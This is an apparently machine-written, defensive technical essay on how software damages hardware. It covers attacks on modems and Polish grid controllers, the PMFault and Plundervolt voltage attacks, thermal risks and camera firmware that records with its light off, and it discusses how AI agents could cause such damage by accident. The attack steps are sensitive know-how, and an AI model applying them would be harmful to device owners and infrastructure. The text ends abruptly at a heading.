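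Black Lotus Labs also argued that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect its models wherever they were used, whereas this failure stayed within one provider. That counts against a faulty update from the manufacturer, but providers send out updates too, and a bad one from Windstream to its own ActionTec routers would have looked much the same. The timing of the malware makes sabotage more likely, and Black Lotus Labs has high confidence that the failure was deliberate. Windstream declined to comment to heise online.

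The practical effects are poorly documented. Black Lotus Labs warned that the outage might have cut people off from emergency services, farmers from crop monitoring during the harvest, and doctors from patients' records, but it gave no confirmed cases. One subscriber reported losing more than $1,500 because of the outage, according to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024).

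### Wind farms and heating plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. CERT Polska attributed them to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, though two security companies suspected a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

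Each farm connects to the grid at an unstaffed substation, which the grid operator monitors and controls remotely. The attackers entered through remote-access equipment that was open to the internet and required a password but no second proof of identity. Inside, controllers still had their factory accounts. Some of these accounts could install firmware, and the attackers used them to load a corrupted version that made the controllers restart endlessly. On another make of controller, the account had root access, and the attackers used it to delete the controller's files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults.

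The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska calculated that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

Some of the controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but the check was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Even when enabled, it was not foolproof in the versions then installed. An optional check has the same weakness as the jumper that motherboard makers left in the open position in the 1990s.

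At the large heating plant, the attackers had obtained accounts that controlled the organisation's whole Windows network. They used the network's ordinary management system to send a wiping program to many computers at once, but the plant's security software recognised the program's behaviour and blocked it.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped the plant's industrial controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but customers still had heat. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the plant assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks.

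The staff's assumption was reasonable, because a controller stops in the same way whether a saboteur or an engineer sends the command. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and became public in 2010, was built for one industrial process. The attackers in Poland instead stopped or erased much of the equipment they could reach, which takes far less knowledge of what the equipment does.

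### Erased memory and the price of a new device

In all four campaigns, investigators describe damage only to the contents of memory. Viasat examined its modems and ruled out harm to any electronic component. A factory with the right equipment could probably have rewritten the memory of most of the disabled devices, but what happened to them varied.

| Device | Effect of a reset | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
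| Camera on which Radware tested BrickerBot (2017) | None | Bricked |
| Sierra Tel modems (2017) | The attack itself had reset them | Provider reinstalled the software |
| Viasat modems (2022) | Full repair, according to Viasat | Nearly 30,000 new modems shipped |
| Windstream routers (2023) | None | Provider replaced them |
| Stopped controllers at the smaller Polish plant (2025) | Cleared the lock | Staff reloaded backups |
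| Controller through which the attackers entered that plant (2025) | None | Still could not start |

A factory reset usually relies on the firmware to restore its original settings, so it needs firmware that still works. Radware's *BrickerBot.3* reports that the test camera did not recover when the researchers used its reset button, presumably because too little of the software was left to respond. A Sierra Tel spokeswoman told Sierra News Online that the malware itself had returned the company's modems to their factory settings, which left them unable to identify themselves to the network.

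Viasat sent out new modems even though a reset would repair the old ones, calling replacement "the most efficient way to restore service". The cheapest repair is to send new software over the network, which Viasat did for some customers, but this only works if the modem can still connect. Otherwise someone has to collect the device, rewrite its memory, test it and send it back. For a mass-produced modem, that can easily cost as much as a new one, and the customer has no connection in the meantime.

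Sierra Tel repaired its modems because customers could bring them to its two offices and because it could not quickly get enough replacements. It had used up its stock of 1,500 modems, and when it tried to order 2,000 more, the manufacturer at first offered 100. The work took almost two weeks, according to Tripwire. A modem's owner bears the cost of the time offline whether the modem's memory is erased or its circuits are burnt. For the Windstream subscriber who lost $1,500, the router was probably a smaller cost than the time offline, and the provider replaced it.

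A US government alert about the Polish attack, quoted by Manufacturing Business Technology, warned that industrial devices without firmware verification "can be permanently damaged". As with the hard drives Kaspersky described, the damage can be permanent in practice even where a repair is possible.

### One account, many devices

Much of the damage came from the misuse of functions that the devices needed. Satellite providers need remote access to reconfigure customers' modems, and technicians need it to install firmware at unstaffed substations.

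Darcy's Copilot scripts had administrator rights on one Surface laptop and could disable only that laptop, while the attackers in Viasat's management network could disable tens of thousands of modems. BrickerBot had no central system to use, but a factory password shared by thousands of devices gives anyone who knows it nearly the same access as a management account for all of them. CERT Polska reports that companies in the Polish energy industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, which has a similar effect.

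Least privilege is hard to apply here because a person who manages every modem needs access to all of them. But that person seldom needs to change them all in the same hour. Limiting how many devices an account can change before somebody checks the results would still allow the work to be done, and a mistake would affect far fewer devices.

Updates can also disable modems by mistake, without an attacker. In early 2023, an official update disabled about 34,000 of T-Mobile's home internet modems, according to an internal memo obtained by The Mobile Report (2023). That is more than the number of replacement modems Viasat had reported shipping. T-Mobile had to swap the disabled modems because they could no longer connect to receive a fix.

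### An agent that manages a network

The investigators reported no involvement by AI agents, and much of what the attackers did is irrelevant to an agent doing authorised work. An agent asked to administer a network already has an account, so it doesn't need to break in. Like the attackers, though, it could use a valid account to disable many devices at once. T-Mobile's faulty update is a closer comparison than any of the four attacks.

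Limiting an agent to an ordinary account on its own computer offers little protection against this kind of damage. A person with an ordinary account on a laptop can still be the administrator of ten thousand modems, because those rights belong to an account on the modems or on the management system. The laptop's operating system detects only a program using the network, which ordinary programs are allowed to do. A computer-use agent could do the same damage through a management page that the person had left open in a browser.

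Asking a person to approve each command helps only if they can see how many devices it will affect. A command to update a group of modems looks the same whether the group has five modems or thirty thousand. Ideally, the person would also see the result of the same update on a few of the devices.

Trial and error is even riskier on network equipment than it was with Brown's BIOS, because a wrong change can cut the connection the agent needs to read the error and send a correction. Someone on site may be able to recover a single router by pressing a button, if the firmware has survived. If the change disables thousands of modems in people's homes, the provider may have to replace them, as Viasat and T-Mobile did.

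The staff at the smaller Polish plant were on site and had backups of the programs, so they could restart the controllers that the attackers had stopped. Before changing anything, an agent could confirm that a backup exists and find out whether anyone is close enough to load it.

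## Processor voltage as a software setting

Software can destroy a processor by raising its supply voltage. This damages the chip itself, whereas investigators of the attacks on routers, modems and grid equipment described damage only to the contents of memory. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes how two server processors were destroyed beyond repair in this way. The attack required root access to the server, but not physical access.

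### Why software sets the voltage

A processor uses most of its power to switch transistors on and off. Every switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance, the ability of the circuit to hold charge. The power used for switching, called dynamic power, is roughly proportional to three quantities:

dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The frequency is the number of clock ticks per second, which sets how fast the processor works. The chip's design largely fixes the capacitance, but software can change the voltage and frequency.

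If the voltage falls by 10% and the frequency stays the same, dynamic power falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its former level. The processor works as fast as before, so each task takes about 19% less energy.

Lowering only the frequency by 10% cuts dynamic power by 10%, but each task then takes about 11% longer, so it uses as much dynamic energy as before. A lower frequency is useful because the processor can then work correctly at a lower voltage. If both fall by 10%, dynamic power falls by about 27%, and each task uses 19% less dynamic energy.

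Processors therefore change voltage and frequency together, and run at high settings only when the workload is heavy. The operating system helps choose the settings because it tracks how busy the computer is and has a setting for whether the owner prefers speed or battery life. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes some of Linux's policies: one keeps the frequency high, another keeps it low, and a third adjusts it to the workload.

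An ordinary account often lets its user choose between such policies in the desktop's power settings. Changing the voltage separately from the frequency requires an administrator account, on machines that allow it.

### Errors from too little voltage, damage from too much

Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage is too low for the frequency, part of a calculation may not finish before the next clock tick, and the processor continues with a wrong result. Raising the frequency without raising the voltage can have the same effect.

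As a processor's voltage drops, some calculations fail sooner than others. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the voltage and caused errors in multiplications but not in additions. They suggest this is because a multiplication passes through a longer chain of circuits, which leaves less time to spare.

Manufacturers supply a little more voltage than a processor needs. The margin an owner can safely remove depends on the chip's frequency, temperature and age. Murdock and colleagues found that it also differs between chips with the same model number. An agent that copied a voltage setting from someone else's laptop of the same model could therefore cause errors on its user's laptop.

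A computer whose processor gets slightly too little voltage may crash, or it may keep running and save wrong results. A crash is often the better outcome, because the user notices it and a restart clears it. Restoring the voltage prevents further errors but doesn't correct the files already saved.

Too much voltage can break through the extremely thin insulation inside a processor's transistors and leave a permanent short circuit. A smaller excess ages the circuits gradually. Excess voltage also produces more heat, but temperature protection may not save the chip, because the insulation can fail before the processor gets hot.

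### Wrong results from phones and laptops

In *CLKSCREW*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) showed that software could cause calculation errors through a phone's power management. Their attack on a Nexus 6 required control of the phone's system software, which an ordinary app does not have. According to Murdock and colleagues, the attack raised the processor's frequency too far for it to work correctly. The resulting errors let the attackers extract secret keys and run their own program in a protected part of the processor.

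Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage of Intel processors to attack SGX, an Intel feature designed to protect a program's data even from someone with root access. The attack required root access. They tested ten processors, mostly laptop models, and nine produced errors, some of which the researchers used to work out secret keys. On the tenth, an older server chip, the voltage setting had no effect.

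The errors in both studies were temporary. Murdock and colleagues report that lowering the voltage too far made computers crash or freeze, which a restart can fix. The lasting harm was to security, because an attacker who has stolen a key still has it after the processor returns to normal.

### Two destroyed server processors

Chen, Oswald and Murdock all worked at the University of Birmingham, and Oswald took part in both studies. Chen and Oswald used a widely sold Supermicro server motherboard with an Intel Xeon processor.

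The researchers first lowered the voltage, as in the earlier study. In 253 attempts over about nine hours, the processor produced wrong results 194 times, and 66 of those results revealed a secret key. These errors were temporary too.

They then raised the voltage far above the processor's specified range. Within a few seconds, this permanently destroyed the processor, and the server could not start. They destroyed a second processor of the same model in the same way, then stopped "for environmental and financial reasons". Two processors are a small sample, but the second failure makes it unlikely that the first processor was defective.

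Two other Supermicro boards crashed when Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage. They didn't try to destroy those machines, because someone else had provided them for remote testing. On an ASRock board, they could not control the voltage precisely but could cut the processor's power. A remote restart left that server in a boot loop, and somebody had to disconnect the power by hand to recover it.

Chen and Oswald argue that root should control all the software on a server but should not be able to damage it physically. In the dispute over UEFI variables, Lennart Poettering had treated root's ability to ruin a system as unavoidable. His view is easier to defend for a person's own computer than for a rented one. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, which gives the customer root access to hardware the company owns. An agent working for that customer could have the same access.

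Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Root access inside it normally doesn't extend to the server's hardware. Murdock and colleagues found no real-world configuration that let a virtual machine change the voltage through the setting they studied.

### The route through the management controller

The voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard, supplies the processor's power. The processor normally sends the regulator a signal that sets the voltage. After the 2019 research, Intel provided a way to stop software from lowering the voltage through the processor.

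On the Supermicro board, the regulator also accepted instructions from the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the server remotely, even when the main processor has crashed or is switched off. Chen and Oswald used this route, so Intel's restriction didn't affect them. The controller has its own firmware on its own chip, and kernel lockdown, which limits what root can do, doesn't control that firmware either.

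Anyone who controlled the management controller could use its connection to the voltage regulator to set a voltage that would destroy the processor. Letting the controller monitor the regulator and letting some customers adjust the voltage were reasonable on their own, but combining them created the problem.

Chen and Oswald trace the destruction to the lack of a fixed voltage limit in the regulator. Such a limit would apply to every command, whether from the processor, the management controller or some other device. The regulator had protection against excessive current, but software could turn it off.

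Attackers have since broken into management controllers outside the laboratory. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a common type of management controller firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, says attackers could use it to cause permanent damage through excessive voltage, but doesn't report that this has happened. The company sells protection against such attacks.

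### How Intel and Supermicro responded

Three groups of researchers reported the voltage problem to Intel between June and August 2019. Intel (2019) published its advisory that December. The affected products included sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several families of Xeon server chips.

As part of the repair, computer makers received a firmware update that could disable the voltage setting. Intel also updated the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, so that SGX would report whether the setting was disabled. A company that sends confidential data to an SGX computer can check that report first and refuse to trust the computer if the setting is still available.

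Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling the setting, but warned that other routes to the voltage might exist. Chen and Oswald later found one.

Intel has since added undervolt protection to its processors. From the 12th generation of Core processors, the chip can block any request from the running operating system to go below a minimum voltage, according to Intel's *What Is Undervolt Protection and How Does It Affect Overclocking*. The protection is on by default, and owners can turn it off only on certain desktop configurations. It would stop an agent with administrator rights from lowering the voltage enough to cause calculation errors, but it does not prevent the excess voltage that destroyed the two Xeons.

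Chen and Oswald told Supermicro about their results in the spring of 2022. In *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), Supermicro promised new, signed firmware for the management controllers of all affected boards. On some product lines, owners who install it cannot go back to unsigned firmware.

The notice covers four product lines, including the X12, even though the X12 board that Chen and Oswald tested already checked firmware signatures and blocked the dangerous messages. Supermicro had also told them that the attacks did not work on that generation. The company may have included the X12 as a precaution. The notice says that a voltage outside the permitted range could "affect normal computations", but doesn't mention that it could destroy the processor, so a server owner could easily have underestimated the danger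 that the update addressed.

Chen and Oswald doubted that signed firmware would be enough, since a future flaw might open another way to the regulator. They wanted manufacturers to use regulators with a built-in voltage limit. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) reported that an attacker could get altered firmware past Supermicro's checks because an earlier repair had been incomplete. Binarly's summary does not mention voltage, but the finding shows that signed firmware was a weaker barrier than a fixed limit would have been. A fixed limit requires different hardware. On the board where Chen and Oswald destroyed the processors, an owner can instead disconnect the regulator from the management controller with two jumpers. The manual did not mention the jumpers, and the researchers recommended that it explain them. Some other boards have no such jumpers, so their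 owners have to rely on firmware.

### What owners lost

Many laptop owners used to lower the processor's voltage slightly to reduce heat and make the battery last longer. A processor that could run reliably with 5% less voltage would use almost 10% less dynamic power at the same speed.

After 2019, computer makers began to remove the option to lower the processor's voltage. Notebookcheck's *Intel and OEMs have killed undervolting* reports that Microsoft removed it from the Surface Pro 7 and Surface Laptop 3, and Dell from two versions of its XPS 15. Notebookcheck calls lowering the voltage "one of the better ways" to reduce temperatures and extend battery life.

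A flight-simulator player who posted in *Plundervolt and OEM knee jerk reactions* found that new firmware had locked the settings he used to control his processor's speed. To keep the heat down, he had to turn off the processor's fastest mode, which cut its speed from 3.9 to 2.3 gigahertz and made the simulator too slow for his liking. This is a single case, and his cooling may have been unusually poor.

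Owners like him probably gained little security in return. Intel says the 2019 vulnerability affects only computers with SGX enabled, and few people use SGX to protect anything at home. The restriction does protect owners against accidents, since a faulty script can no longer lower the voltage and corrupt their work. Whether that justifies the loss depends on how often people let scripts change such settings. This was rare in 2019 but is probably more common now that agents write the scripts.

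Intel's newer design is a better compromise. An owner can still lower the voltage in the firmware settings before the operating system starts, and the processor then uses that voltage as the new minimum. Intel notes that some computer makers don't show these settings, so many laptop owners still can't lower the voltage.

### Excess voltage without an attacker

The best-known recent case of voltage damage came from Intel's own microcode. Many desktop computers with 13th- and 14th-generation Core processors became unstable. Intel examined returned chips and confirmed that the microcode had been requesting too much voltage.

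Hannaford, writing for Intel in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, explains that a circuit distributing the clock signal ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. The damage accumulates and raises the minimum voltage the processor needs. Eventually the normal voltage is too low, and the computer starts making errors.

No account type could have protected these owners, because the processor made the requests itself. Intel released several microcode updates, including a later one that followed reports of computers that had run for days under light load. The updates limit further ageing but can't reverse what has already happened, and Intel told people whose computers were already unstable to contact the computer's manufacturer or Intel's customer support. An agent asked to find out why such a computer keeps crashing could spend a long time looking for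 a software fault when the cause is the aged processor.

AMD processors have had a similar problem. Some motherboards supplied too much voltage when owners turned on a faster memory mode, according to ArchWiki, a reference site written by Linux users. Several processors failed, some with discolouration or bulges. A firmware update corrects the voltage, but a failed processor needs replacing.

Ordinary calculations may also wear out a processor faster than expected. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) estimates by modelling that a program written to cause wear could, without special rights, shorten the life of one part of a processor more than sevenfold. This estimate covers one processor design and is much weaker evidence than the failure of two Xeon processors.

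The processors that train and run AI models have a related problem on a much larger scale. When thousands of their circuits become busy at once, the current can briefly rise well above its normal level. *PACER* (2026) warns that uncontrolled surges can damage the voltage regulators or even start a fire. Manufacturers therefore need a fail-safe that works whatever program is running. It must allow for inaccurate measurements and delays by acting well before the current becomes dangerous, which slows the processor somewhat when surges are frequent.

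## Heat, fans and heavy computing loads

Unlike damage from excess voltage, heat usually builds up slowly enough for a computer to measure it and react. Current computers can do this in several ways, some of which software can't turn off. Most known accidents have involved a cooling failure or a badly made part.

### How a computer controls its temperature

A processor contains temperature sensors, and other sensors measure temperatures in the rest of the computer. As the readings rise, several parts of the computer share the work of speeding up the fans, then slowing the computer, and finally switching it off.

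| Response | What runs it |
|---|---|
| Speeding up the fans | Firmware, the operating system or a driver, depending on the machine |
| Slowing devices that are getting warm | Operating system |
| Slowing the processor at its temperature limit | The processor itself |
| Hibernating or shutting down | Operating system |
| Stopping the processor and cutting the power | The processor, motherboard and firmware |

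Microsoft's *Passive and Active Cooling Modes* explains that a manufacturer can divide a computer into zones with their own sensors. When a zone gets too warm, Windows can run a fan or slow the devices in that zone. If the temperature keeps rising, Windows hibernates, or shuts down if hibernation isn't available. This usually takes less than a second, according to Microsoft, and programs get no chance to save their work. The hardware has its own limit, usually slightly higher, at which the power must go off immediately. Firmware has to check the temperature before Windows starts.

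The processor slows itself down when it gets too hot, without relying on Windows. In the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) states that this slowing is always on and needs no driver. The processor first lowers its frequency and voltage. If it is still too hot at the lowest settings, it runs its clock only a quarter of the time, in cycles of 32 microseconds. The factory sets the temperature at which slowing begins, and software can lower that temperature but not raise it. At about 125°C, according to Intel, the processor stops completely and signals the motherboard. WikiChip's *Thermal protection* says the motherboard is then supposed to cut the power, so this last step depends on the motherboard working properly.

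Graphics processors have similar limits. In one example from *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the fan is set to hold the processor at 83°C. The processor slows at 92°C and shuts down at 95°C.

Any account can run a program that heats the processor, but changing how the computer responds to the heat normally requires more access. For example, changing the temperatures at which Linux starts the fan or slows the processor requires administrator rights, according to Intel's *Thermal Profiles User Guide*.

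### A warning from 2005

In *Potential Thermal Security Risks* (2005), Dadvar and Skadron of the University of Virginia argued that software control of cooling was a security risk, though they knew of no real attacks.

They argued that few programs make a processor produce as much heat as it can, so manufacturers save money by designing the cooling for the hottest typical program and relying on automatic slowing when a program produces more heat. A malicious program could slow a computer down by working the processor hard enough. If software could also stop the fans, raise the voltage or turn off the automatic slowing, the program might do permanent damage.

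The two researchers tested this on a desktop computer with an Intel Pentium 4 processor. At normal room temperature with the fans running, even programs written to stress the processor didn't trigger automatic slowing. With the fans off, the processor slowed to about half speed. When the researchers also disabled the slowing, the processor overheated and triggered its emergency reset in about 5 minutes, compared with 40 minutes when the slowing was on. Some resets corrupted the file system, which then had to repair itself.

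Most of these controls needed administrator rights. But an administrator had installed a popular fan-control driver that accepted requests from any program, so the researchers could force a reset from an ordinary user account.

Dadvar and Skadron kept the Pentium 4 running at 95°C, about 20 degrees above its usual maximum. They expected this to age the processor faster, but they did not destroy one. Their worst case was an older AMD processor, the Athlon XP, because early motherboards for it had no adequate emergency shutdown. A popular video showed a processor burning up after the failure of its heat sink, the metal block that carries heat away. Dadvar and Skadron said they had not tried this themselves.

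Later hardware has changed several of these conditions. Software could turn off automatic slowing on the Pentium 4, but Intel's 2026 datasheet rules this out for the processors it covers. AMD built an emergency shutdown into its next generation, the Athlon 64. According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 3080 vs. RTX 5080 Thermals*, owners of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 cards can no longer raise the temperature limit, or lower it as a precaution.

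Dadvar and Skadron also worried that a processor with only one or two sensors could overheat away from those sensors. Newer processors have more sensors, though still relatively few. In *Software-based Thermal Glitching*, Andriesse and Roggel (2026) heated an Intel processor in rapid bursts, and the processor's control system detected this and responded. Their other tests are continuing.

Software can still control the fans on many computers, although Windows now blocks some of the drivers that fan utilities used. Stopping a fan is less dangerous than it was in 2005, because a modern processor will then slow itself down regardless of what software requests. Dadvar and Skadron asked for hardware that stays safe even when an attacker controls the operating system, and manufacturers have largely provided this for processor temperature.

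The two researchers expected somebody to try a heat virus eventually. Almost two decades later, Skadron said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Temperature* that slowing a computer was "an annoyance" and that he worried more about attackers using temperature to steal information. The article concluded that heat attacks still seemed difficult and often needed laboratory conditions.

### The graphics driver that Nvidia withdrew

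In March 2010, Nvidia withdrew version 196.75 of its graphics driver after customers reported problems with fan speeds. The driver had passed Microsoft's certification for Windows. *NVIDIA pulls potentially-lethal 196.75 GeForce driver* (Mann, 2010) reports that the driver failed to speed up the fans when a game put the card under load. One player saw a temperature of 104°C while playing StarCraft 2. Blizzard, the game's developer, told players to go back to an older driver.

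Installing the driver required an administrator account. After that, anyone could overheat the card by playing a game from an ordinary account. The Linux driver may have had the same problem, since Foutras (2010) passed on a similar warning from Nvidia in an Arch Linux bug report.

Automatic protection probably prevented lasting damage on many machines. Blizzard received reports of games slowing down intermittently, which happens when a graphics card gets too hot. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Forceware 196.75 Taken Offline* warned that the fan might stop during a game and the overheated card would then shut down. In either case, the owner could fix the problem by replacing the driver.

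Some owners said their cards had failed permanently. It's hard to know how many of these failures the driver caused, because graphics cards also fail for other reasons and owners were likely to blame the driver for any failure that week. Readers who commented on AnandTech blamed it for several dead cards, and one said the card's maker had agreed to take it back, but nobody published an examination of the failed cards. Permanent damage is still plausible, because other parts of a card, such as memory and voltage regulators, also heat up, and a sensor in the graphics processor may not show how hot they are.

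Nvidia released a corrected driver on 16 March, and *GeForce/ION Driver Release 197 197.13* (2010) asked users to remove the faulty one. HEXUS reported that the company apologised to customers who had "experienced quality issues".

A coding agent asked to update a graphics driver in the first days of March 2010 could easily have chosen this driver, because it was new, official and certified. The agent would have had little reason to suspect a fault afterwards, because the fan problem appeared only under heavy load.

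### The graphics cards that failed in New World

In July 2021, people testing Amazon's online game New World reported that it was destroying their graphics cards. Most of the attention went to Nvidia's RTX 3090, which cost about $1,500. The game's main menu had no limit on its frame rate, so the card drew the same simple picture as many times a second as it could.

The game had no special access to the hardware and could run from an ordinary user account. It used the standard Windows functions for drawing graphics, according to an Amazon statement reproduced in PC Gamer's *Amazon's New World MMO is reportedly killing $1,500 Nvidia GPUs*. Amazon called the game safe to play but promised to limit the menu's frame rate the same day.

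EVGA, which made many of the failed cards, later said it had received about two dozen dead RTX 3090s. It X-rayed them and found poor soldering around the transistors that control the card's power supply. These cards were significantly less than 1% of the RTX 3090s the company had sold, according to Dexter's *EVGA explains why some of its RTX 3090s were blowing up in New World*. They came from an early production run in 2020, according to TechSpot. EVGA sent replacements without waiting for owners to return the broken cards.

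The percentage understates the risk to players, because most RTX 3090 owners had probably never opened the test version of New World. The count also covers only one model from one manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Poor Soldering, Not Amazon, Killed 24 EVGA RTX 3090 GPUs* mentions alleged failures of other cards, including some with AMD's Radeon processors.

EVGA ruled out the fan controller, which many people had blamed, and said that electrical noise had made monitoring programs misread a working controller. Igor's Lab, a hardware testing site, disagreed. Its tester still saw the fan controller on an EVGA RTX 3080 malfunction for a few seconds at a time, even when the game was running at an ordinary 50 to 70 frames a second. That suggests EVGA's cards had a fan problem as well, but it doesn't show that the fans destroyed the RTX 3090s. EVGA's explanation is better supported because the company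 had the failed cards and the X-rays, though it was investigating its own product.

A graphics card should survive drawing any picture a game sends it. Its temperature and power limits exist for this reason, and they evidently worked on nearly all cards. But the limits are set for cards with sound parts, and a weak solder joint can fail while the graphics processor is still within its temperature limit. The menu was wasteful, and Amazon was right to change it, but another demanding program might have broken the same cards later, and an agent running a long calculation on them would have been just as capable of doing so.

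### Thousands of processors changing load together

In a data centre, software can also strain equipment outside the computers. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how this happens when tens of thousands of graphics processors train one AI model.

The processors work in step during training. Each processes its own share of the data at nearly full power, then they all stop to combine their results, and their power use drops almost to the idle level. Each cycle takes anywhere from less than a second to tens of seconds.

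According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), Nvidia's H100 processor draws up to 700 watts when working and about 100 when idle. The power supply loses a tenth of the power it takes in, so the 600-watt difference requires about 667 watts from the grid. For 100,000 processors, that is a load of about 67 megawatts that switches on and off with every cycle.

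Swings of this size can strain a data centre's transformers and power distribution units. They can also reach the grid, where the timing matters as much as the size. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate, and a load that changes at one of those frequencies can build up a large oscillation from repeated small pushes. Choukse and colleagues give three ranges:

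- Below 1 cycle a second, distant parts of the grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines.
- From about 1 to 2.5 cycles a second, generators in the same power station or in neighbouring ones can do so.
- From about 7 to over 100 cycles a second, the shaft of a turbine and its generator can twist back and forth. If this goes on for long, the metal can weaken or the shaft can break.

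Most of the variation in the training job they measured was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. By their own figures, that overlaps with the first two ranges but not the third, so a broken shaft is the least likely of these outcomes unless a job also produces faster swings. They report no cases of a shaft breaking this way. They say utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing, but they cite a report from 2019, well before training jobs reached this size.

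There is better evidence that data centres can make the grid oscillate. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours. The American utility Dominion traced it to an area full of data centres, and the owner of one site confirmed that the cause was its backup power units, not its computing work. In another case, Dominion recorded a regular swing of 0.4 cycles a second that came from the load, though the utility at first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability.

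### How operators smooth the load

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. The first gives the processors useless work during the pauses. Their program, Firefly, starts multiplying matrices when a processor's activity drops and stops when the training resumes. It slowed the training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy, and a crash in the extra work can crash the training too.

The second is built into Nvidia's GB200 processors. An operator can set a minimum power level and limit how fast the power rises or falls. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the processor's rated power, training used 10.5% more energy. The feature also has a limited lifetime, so the processor tracks how much it has been used. It isn't always enough, because brief peaks can reach 110% of the rated power. With a 90% minimum, power can therefore still vary by 20% of the rated level, while a utility might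 allow a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

The third remedy is to put energy storage in each rack of computers. The storage charges during the pauses and supplies extra power when the work resumes, so it wastes little energy, but it costs more and takes up space. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with smoothing on the processors and adding a monitoring system that can slow the job or disconnect equipment if a dangerous oscillation begins.

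*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing the load by filling the pauses with extra work eliminated the training pulses on a cluster spanning a whole data-centre region.

Anyone with permission to start a training job on such a cluster can cause these swings without controlling the power equipment. That could include an agent running experiments for a research team. Firefly depends on cooperation between the customer and the cloud company, and may need adjusting when the job changes. Protection that the operator controls is safer because it works even if the person or agent starting the job doesn't know about the problem.

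### The risk to a single computer

Permanent heat damage is unlikely on a current computer in good condition, even if an agent keeps it busy all night. The processor slows down before it reaches a dangerous temperature, and the computer shuts down if that isn't enough. Losing unsaved work in an emergency shutdown is more likely than permanent damage. Years of work at high temperatures may age the processor somewhat faster. Nobody has published a failure rate for heavy computing on ordinary laptops, so this judgement is based on how the protections work and how few confirmed cases there are.

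Old, defective or badly cooled machines are less certain to withstand heavy loads. An Athlon XP on an early motherboard could burn out if its cooling failed. An RTX 3090 with bad soldering could pass every check its owner knew how to make. Dust and blocked vents trigger a computer's emergency protections more often, and Dadvar and Skadron triggered automatic slowing just by partly covering the vents. The owner of a home-built computer may have fitted the heat sink badly, or turned off a motherboard protection years ago and forgotten.

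A short test can miss a cooling fault. Dadvar and Skadron's computer ran for about 40 minutes with its fans off before it reset, so a machine with a dead fan could pass a ten-minute test and still overheat later, when nobody is there to notice.

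## Cameras, batteries and printers that accept new firmware

Webcams, laptop batteries, printers, touchpads and Wi-Fi cards contain small processors that run their own firmware. The computer can often replace this firmware, which lets the manufacturer fix faults after the sale. But many devices accept new firmware without checking who made it, and it can change almost anything the old firmware controlled, including safety limits.

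Some devices keep their firmware in flash memory. Others have no permanent copy, and the operating system sends them one each time the computer starts. Chromium's *Peripheral firmware security*, a set of rules for devices in computers that run Google's ChromeOS, describes the second arrangement as more common. That arrangement also makes repair easier, because a bad copy disappears when the device loses power.

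### A camera light that could stay off

In 2008, the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures remotely. They took more than 30,000 over the next 18 months. The first sign of the monitoring was the green light next to the camera, which came on briefly with each picture.

*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2013) showed that a program running under an ordinary user account could replace the firmware in an Apple laptop's built-in camera and make it record with the indicator light off. The finding applies only to Apple's first built-in iSight cameras, which the company used until about 2008.

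Apple had tried to prevent the camera from recording with its light off by wiring the light to the image sensor, so that it came on whenever the sensor was recording. But this link depended on a sensor setting that new firmware could change, so the light still depended partly on software, unlike a real hardware cut-out.

The experiment harmed privacy but did not damage the camera. The iSight had no permanent storage for its firmware, so switching the computer off and on again should have restored Apple's version. In a second experiment, Brocker and Checkoway made the camera act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer.

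The researchers reported both problems to Apple in the summer of 2013. Apple's staff contacted them several times but didn't tell them of any plan to fix the problems. The researchers published their own fix, an addition to the kernel that stopped programs without root access from replacing the firmware. It worked so well that one of them spent over an hour looking for faults in their camera program before noticing that the fix was blocking it. A complete fix would have required different hardware, because the camera's chip accepted new firmware whatever firmware it was already running.

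According to Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, the MacBook Neo is designed to prevent untrusted software from using the camera without the indicator showing, even if the software has root access or runs in the kernel.

### Seven bricked batteries

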